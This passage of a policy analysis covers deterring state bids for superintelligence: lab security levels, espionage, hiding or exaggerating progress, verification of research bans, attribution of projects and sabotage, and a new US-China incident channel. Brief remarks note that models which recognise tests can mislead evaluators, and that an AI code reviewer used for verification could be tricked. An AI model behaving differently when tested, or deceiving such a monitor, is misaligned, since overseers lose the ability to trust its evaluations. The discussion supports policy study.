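In the illustrative model, the state that stopped about half of all bids stops only 13% if better security at the rival's laboratories halves both its chance of noticing a bid and its chance of successful sabotage. If the state mistakenly strikes 5% of abstainers, and abstaining itself does the rival no harm, the loss needed to deter a bid rises from about 1.1 times the rival's expected prize to 11.5 times.

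In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his commentary on the MAIM proposal, Hendrycks says he would put security against terrorists, criminals and insiders (SL3 or SL4) ahead of security against superpowers (SL5), which he considers extremely difficult and much less crucial. He and Khoja also advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends nearly the opposite, a national effort to reach SL5. Many practitioners seem closer to Nevo's view. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The group ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. None of their top ten priorities involves leaving a way in for rival intelligence services.

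SL4 looks like a reasonable compromise because it would keep out criminals but not a determined superpower, though AI may be narrowing the gap between the two. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources more dangerous, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that current models may already rival some of the most sophisticated groups at hacking. A company that stayed vulnerable to Chinese intelligence might then also be vulnerable to any criminal with a good enough model.

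Inspections could in principle provide visibility without relying on weak security. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could examine a developer's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. Scher also favors automated code review but notes that outside inspectors would have to be sure the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI.

### The watcher can also steal

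Arnold warns that there is little difference between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get there first. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which might keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter on their article argues that theft is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap that makes a rival dangerous.

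Stealing a copy of an unreleased model would give the declaring state better evidence, because it could run its own tests instead of relying on a source's description. It would also have less reason to attack, since it would no longer be so far behind. But there would be one more copy of a dangerous system to secure, and the state would be closer to making its own bid for superintelligence.

The victim can't easily tell why someone is in its network. An intruder copying test results could be stealing methods, preparing sabotage or checking for a bid for superintelligence. A company that discovers the intrusion will probably assume the worst and improve its security, so the state may lose its access just when it has proved useful.

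### What atomic spies learned, and when

In the 1940s, the Soviet Union chose to steal nuclear secrets rather than rely on observation. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and theoretical physicist, was already passing on secrets from British nuclear research before he joined the Manhattan Project. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the project, offered to help the Soviet Union in 1944. By the spring of 1945, before the first American nuclear test, both had supplied information about separating uranium isotopes. Altogether, spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

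The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium bomb, which came from two separate spies. The Soviet leadership feared that the Americans were feeding it false information, so the second copy greatly increased its confidence in the first. Soviet scientists still checked the material laboriously, then copied the design for the bomb they tested in August 1949.

The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved it two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, wonders whether checking the stolen information took as much time as it saved, but he accepts that the spies removed much uncertainty.

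Stolen designs also weakened controls on the supply of uranium. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best ore, leaving the Soviet Union with poorer ore that was costly to enrich. The plutonium design gave it a way to use that ore. Stolen algorithms could similarly help a rival make do with fewer or weaker chips.

American counterintelligence did not identify Fuchs until 1949, when codebreakers matched his history to details in old Soviet cables. So the Soviet Union, the more closed of the two countries, had a detailed view of the American project, while the United States misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about four years.

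The case suggests what a state with excellent access to a rival's project may do if it thinks it can catch up. It does not test a red line, because the Soviet Union was an American ally until 1945 and could not have stopped the project anyway.

### Hiding progress and exaggerating it

A red line gives a rival a reason to look less advanced than it is. Arnold expects that a state might combine secrecy with disinformation, perhaps designed by AI, and considers this a rational way to avoid sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar option for the United States, which could deliberately make its progress hard to judge while hardening its projects and promising massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear red lines.

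A rival could also show outsiders a weaker model than its best. Even if they test its best model, the results can mislead, because evaluators lack methods that work reliably on models that can recognise a test.

States and companies also exaggerate their capabilities. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile force, and many Americans believed that their country had fallen behind. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. An AI company may exaggerate its progress to attract investors and staff, without considering how a foreign intelligence agency will interpret its claims.

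Both kinds of deception weaken evidence. In the earlier example, seeing one signal raised the chance of a bid from 5% to 30%. If rivals learned to hide that signal in half of the bids that would have shown it, seeing it would raise the chance to only 17%. If boasting made the signal appear in 40% of innocent projects instead of 10%, seeing it would raise the chance to just under 10%.

Analysts can expose some lies about a record-breaking training run by comparing the claim with the rival's known chips and power supply. They cannot check a claim that 20 people have found a much better algorithm in this way, so such a breakthrough is among the easiest things to hide or invent. A second human source is useful only if it is independent, since two people repeating the same office rumour count as one source.

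### Verifying limits on research

In June 2026 Scher, who works at MIRI, catalogued 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. Twelve would apply to declared organisations such as today's AI companies, five would check what known chips are doing, and three would stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. The other eight would help find or prevent covert projects. Scher assumes that an agreement is in force. The last column below is an assessment of what a declaring state could do without an agreement.

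| Mechanism against covert projects | How it would work | Possible without the rival's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secure channels, rewards and asylum for people who report secret projects | Partly, but the state can't protect people who stay in the rival's territory |
| Intelligence on known targets | Agencies monitor organisations and people likely to break the rules | Yes |
| Intelligence to find unknown targets | Agencies look for projects that nobody has identified | Yes |
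| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials | Only with people who have left |
| Search warrants and inspections | An international body approves searches of buildings, files and computers | No |
| Emphasis by leaders | Leaders declare that secret work is a serious offence, even under orders | No |
| Lie detection | Examiners add a further check to interviews | Only with people who have left |
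| Sting operations | Investigators pose as recruiters or chip buyers for a secret project | In theory, at great risk |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective of these, partly because research needs so little equipment. About half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a covert team would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

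The model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But its informants are protected by law, whereas people who expose a state's secret project could face prison or worse. People sometimes reveal such projects anyway, as they did with Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, but it can take many years.

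A ban would also deter some people from taking part. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate depends on governments enforcing the ban, and a government running its own secret project would protect its researchers from punishment.

Among the checks on known chips, Scher especially favours reviewing the code of training runs for unfamiliar methods. If a covert team developed a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and then tried to use it in a large data centre that inspectors monitor, the review could detect it. The review would miss the algorithm if the team had enough hidden chips to train a model with it in secret.

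## Attributing a project and proving it to others

If satellite images, chip records and a well-placed source convince the declaring state that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, it still has to work out who. If one of its own companies loses a training run, the state may also have to work out whether a rival sabotaged it, and if so, which one. People call both problems attribution, but solving one doesn't solve the other.

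### Does MAIM need attribution?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because of clear attribution, which AI lacks. They think advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, or attack as a swarm with no obvious operator. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a point about sabotage. A company that expects to lose its training run to sabotage has less reason to start one, whoever the saboteur is. Anonymity can also make the threat more believable, because a saboteur who expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation.

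But they also want mild early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival knows who attacked and why. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts how Stuxnet disrupted Iran's centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people. An attack like that can slow a project, but it doesn't show the victim where anyone's line is.

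Attribution of the bid itself is harder to do without. If the declaring state punishes the rival for a third country's project, it breaks its assurance to the rival. In the earlier illustrative model, such mistakes add to q, the chance of a strike on a rival that has abstained. If the declaring state stops half of all bids and the rival loses nothing by abstaining unless it is struck, raising q from 5% to 20% increases the loss needed to deter a bid from 1.1 to 1.67 times the value of the prize.

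### Who owns it, who rents it and who runs it

A data centre has a fixed location, so the declaring state usually knows whose territory it is on. But the owner of the chips, the tenant, the developer of the model and any government behind the project may all be from different countries. The table sets out these layers for Stargate Abilene and for a deal that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025, in which an Indonesian telecoms company bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a Shanghai start-up to use.

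| Layer | Stargate Abilene | The Indonesian deal | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | Indosat, whose main shareholders are from Qatar and Hong Kong | Sales records, customs records and company accounts |
| Tenant | OpenAI | INF Tech, from Shanghai | The owner's contracts and bills |
| Host country | United States | Indonesia | The location of the building |
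| Developer of the model | OpenAI | INF Tech | Staff, code and the finished model |
| Government behind it | President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, but private companies are paying for it | Unknown | Orders, budgets and the role of officials |

The Indonesian deal is much too small for a bid. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the example training run would take about ten months on the deal's chips. But a larger deal could have the same structure. Also in November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China. Such rentals were legal at the time. A state would miss this training if it watched only Chinese territory, but it would raise many false alarms if it treated every data centre in Malaysia as Chinese.

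American tenants can be just as hard to identify. In October 2025 the data centre company Applied Digital announced a lease of about $5 billion for 200 megawatts at a site in North Dakota, but described the tenant only as a large American cloud company with a good credit rating. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, the site could hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese analyst could learn the rent, the power and the length of the lease from the announcement, but not who would use the chips. The cloud company might also rent the chips to other customers, who can change within days without any visible change to the building.

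Cloud companies' contracts and bills are the best record of who is using the chips. The United States can demand these records from American providers, even for servers abroad, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to steal them.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels that also suit a bid for superintelligence quite well. At the tactical level, investigators study technical traces, which here would include chips, power use and code. At the operational level, they work out how the pieces fit together, for example whether four sites with different owners are training one model. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why. Satellites and power meters help mostly at the tactical level and hardly at all at the strategic one.

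Rid and Buchanan also treat attribution as a matter of degree that depends partly on the political stakes. This agrees with the earlier point that a state needs much less confidence to launch a quiet cyber operation than a missile strike. It needs even less evidence to ask its rival a question.

### When a company's project counts as its state's

Private companies run most frontier AI projects, so the declaring state has to decide when to hold a government responsible for one. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what private parties do if it instructs, directs or controls them, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own.

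Funding a project does not by itself make a state legally responsible for it. The United States financed, armed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this alone did not make it responsible for their abuses. For that, it would have needed effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. By that standard, cheap electricity or a government contract would not be enough to attribute a company's training run to a state. But a state also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, as the court held in 1949 in a case about mines that had damaged British warships off Albania.

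These rules apply to unlawful acts, and no treaty forbids building superintelligence. A declaring state could still borrow the tests and say in advance which it will use. Evidence of direction might include:

- officials ordering a training run or choosing its goals
- the government taking chips from other companies to supply the project
- staff needing security clearances
- the armed forces getting the results before anyone else.

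To show tolerance, the declaring state would need evidence that the government knew about the project, could have stopped it and chose not to.

Ordinary closeness between companies and officials is weak evidence of a state project. Chinese analysts might see one in Anthropic and OpenAI's consultation with the US government over their cryptography findings, though a responsible company would do the same. American analysts face a similar problem because, as Arnold observes, the Chinese government can demand its companies' help at any time. If analysts treat potential control as sufficient evidence, they must count every leading Chinese laboratory as a state project, but if they require a written order, any government can pursue superintelligence through a company and deny involvement.

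Tolerance looks like the more workable test, because the declaring state can create the evidence itself by telling the rival government what it has found and asking it to stop the project. If the government stops the project or allows an inspection, there is nothing to punish. If it refuses, it can no longer say that it didn't know. But the warning reveals what the declaring state knows and gives the rival time to hide the rest. Waiting four weeks for an answer would also lengthen the response in the earlier illustration from 16 weeks to 20.

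The same test could apply to host countries. Baliga and colleagues discuss a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory, whether or not they approved it. They warn that the location of a server is weak evidence of guilt, so the policy could lead to retaliation against innocent states. Host governments have less excuse with large data centres. A hacker can route an attack through a country without anyone there noticing, but a tenant running 100,000 chips needs about 130 megawatts of power, which the host could notice and cut off.

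### How suspicion of one state helps another

Baliga and colleagues built their model for cyberattacks, with one defender and several possible attackers.

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity. It attacks if its gain is worth more than the added risk of punishment.
2. The defender sees a signal, which may point to the right attacker, the wrong one or nobody. A signal can also appear when there has been no attack.
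3. The defender works out how likely each attacker is to be guilty, and punishes those for which the benefit of punishment outweighs the risk of a mistake.

As with p − q in the earlier model, what deters an attacker is how much attacking raises its chance of punishment. The defender judges guilt by Bayes' rule:

chance that state B is guilty = B's attack rate × chance that B's attack gives this signal ÷ overall chance of this signal.

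The overall chance includes attacks by every state as well as false alarms, so the blame that falls on B depends partly on what other states do. Suppose the evidence fits B twice as well as it fits A, and there are no false alarms. If both states attack equally often, the chance that B is guilty is 67%. If A starts attacking four times as often, that chance falls to 33%. B is then less likely to be punished, so it attacks more as well.

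States can also exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, an impostor does best by imitating a state that is aggressive and easy to identify.

#### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and punishes a country only if it is more than 75% sure that country attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of all attacks. One signal indicates an attack by Israel with 76% probability, and another can only indicate an attack by Saudi Arabia. Iran therefore punishes each country when its signal appears, and both show some restraint.

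Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be sure that Saudi Arabia is behind the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops punishing Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity, and because some of its attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence about Israel also falls below 75%. Iran stops punishing Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

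Conclusive evidence can also lead to more attacks. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. Incidents without the code now look more like false alarms, so the United States punishes them less often. As a result, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

Some improvements always help, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are easy to identify. A defender can also benefit from committing in advance to how it will respond. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either a strong or a middling signal. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the middling one, and it suffers fewer attacks. A declared red line is such a commitment,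 so the result favours promising a firm response to clear evidence and tolerating ambiguous cases.

The model gives less support to the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder. Giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because a defender that is unsure may use it instead of the severe one. But the model leaves out the reasons for having mild options, which are to send warnings and avoid escalation.

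#### Applying the model to sabotage and to bids

The model applies to sabotage with little change if the defender is the AI developer's government. Suppose China declares a red line and an American training run then fails. Investigators find evidence of sabotage that fits China and Russia equally well. If the declaration makes them think China is four times as likely as Russia to attack, they will be 80% confident that China did it. Russia could therefore sabotage the run and have the United States wrongly blame China, with confidence above the 75% threshold for a missile strike. Russia might have a motive. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states with weak AI programmes to be especially worried about being overtaken.

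The warning about better detection also applies to bids for superintelligence. A satellite programme that finds many more data centres without identifying their tenants could create the same problem as Iran's improved sensors. But misidentification should be less common than with cyberattacks, because few states could attempt a bid and data centres don't move.

A bid for superintelligence is also still under way when the declaring state responds, whereas a cyberattack may already be over. This helps Hendrycks and Khoja's case, because a state can disable a data centre without knowing who is using it. But it would not know who might retaliate, or whether the same tenant had another site.

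Baliga and colleagues also assume that one attacker's gains do not depend on what the others do. In a race for superintelligence, those gains would depend on the others, since a state that sees another trying to build it has an extra reason to try too.

### Convincing other people

The declaring state has to convince its rival, its allies and its own public, and each needs different evidence. A rival government that is directing a bid already knows the bid is real, and only has to believe that the declaring state knows too. One correct detail in a private message could be enough, such as the date of the next training run. But if only 20 people knew the date, the rival's counterintelligence service would have only those 20 to investigate. A government unaware of what one of its companies is doing would need more detail so that it could investigate for itself.

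Allies and the public have to judge whether the bid exists, usually without seeing the best evidence. Suppose an ally has seen only a satellite image, which leaves it 30% confident, like the single signal in the earlier example. The declaring state has the same image and a secret source whose report is nine times as likely if the bid is real, so it is 79% confident. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the declaring state is above the threshold for a missile strike. The declaring state can ask for the ally's trust, but the ally may suspect it of wanting to hold back a competitor.

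The declaring state can partly avoid the problem of exposing its source by using what the source says to find publicly available evidence. Commercial satellite images, building permits and company accounts can establish a data centre's size and ownership. They can't show that its tenant is automating AI research, and the state would most need to publish its source's information to prove that.

States have become better at attributing cyberattacks, often with help from private companies, and have attributed much of the significant activity in cyberspace (Egloff, *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*). This gives some grounds for optimism. But victims of a cyberattack can publish what they find on their own computers, whereas the best evidence of a bid for superintelligence is inside the rival's laboratory.

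#### Iraq in 2003

The best-known public false alarm concerned Iraq. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the UN Security Council. He repeated the defector Curveball's story about mobile laboratories and said that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets.

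On 7 March the IAEA told the council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Nobody doubted that any banned weapons in Iraq would be Iraq's, but the American government was still wrong about whether they existed. Publishing the evidence let outsiders check some of it, and inspectors exposed several errors before the 2003 war, but the government trusted its own assessment more. A large shipment of AI chips would be ambiguous in the same way as Iraq's aluminium tubes, because it would fit a bid for superintelligence and a commercial cloud service equally well.

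The mistake also made people less willing to believe later charges. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. In August 2013 a nerve agent killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the British government published an intelligence assessment that blamed the Syrian government. Parliament still voted against military action, with many members citing Iraq. UN inspectors confirmed the following month that someone had used sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who. Their finding therefore did not settle who was responsible, and Russia blamed the rebels.

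### Where a state could raise a suspicion

A state needs a channel to deliver a private warning, and the United States and China have begun to set up one that could carry it. The presidents' two-day summit in Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments published statements about a new dialogue and an incident channel (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

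The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the two titles are closer in meaning than they look. But this also means the dialogue may not cover superintelligence in the usual sense, and two governments that use different words for the subject could easily misunderstand a warning about it.

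A week after those statements, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described an emergency notification system as something the United States would propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In November he said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that he gave no starting date and did not explain how officials would handle alerts. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the plans include no commitment to slow AI development.

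When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They also discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

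| Subject | What the governments have put in writing | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both announced it in September | Whether it covers bids for superintelligence |
| Incident channel | Both agreed in September to set one up | When it starts, what counts as an incident and who must reply |
| Sharing methods for testing models | The US Treasury published Bessent's remarks in November | Which models and results it covers |
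| People's role in military AI decisions | No joint text | What counts as involvement and how anyone would check |
| Questions about a suspected bid | Nothing | Whether a state may ask and whether it would get an answer |

As Bessent describes it, the channel is for incidents involving a government's own models, such as a dangerous malfunction. A suspected bid is different because the government with the information is the one asking. Either side could still use the channel to ask about a data centre in a third country, or to deny sabotaging a failed training run. A denial could help if it included details the other side could check.

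A direct line is useful only if someone answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular talks would also give officials practice asking about unexplained projects while the questions were still routine.
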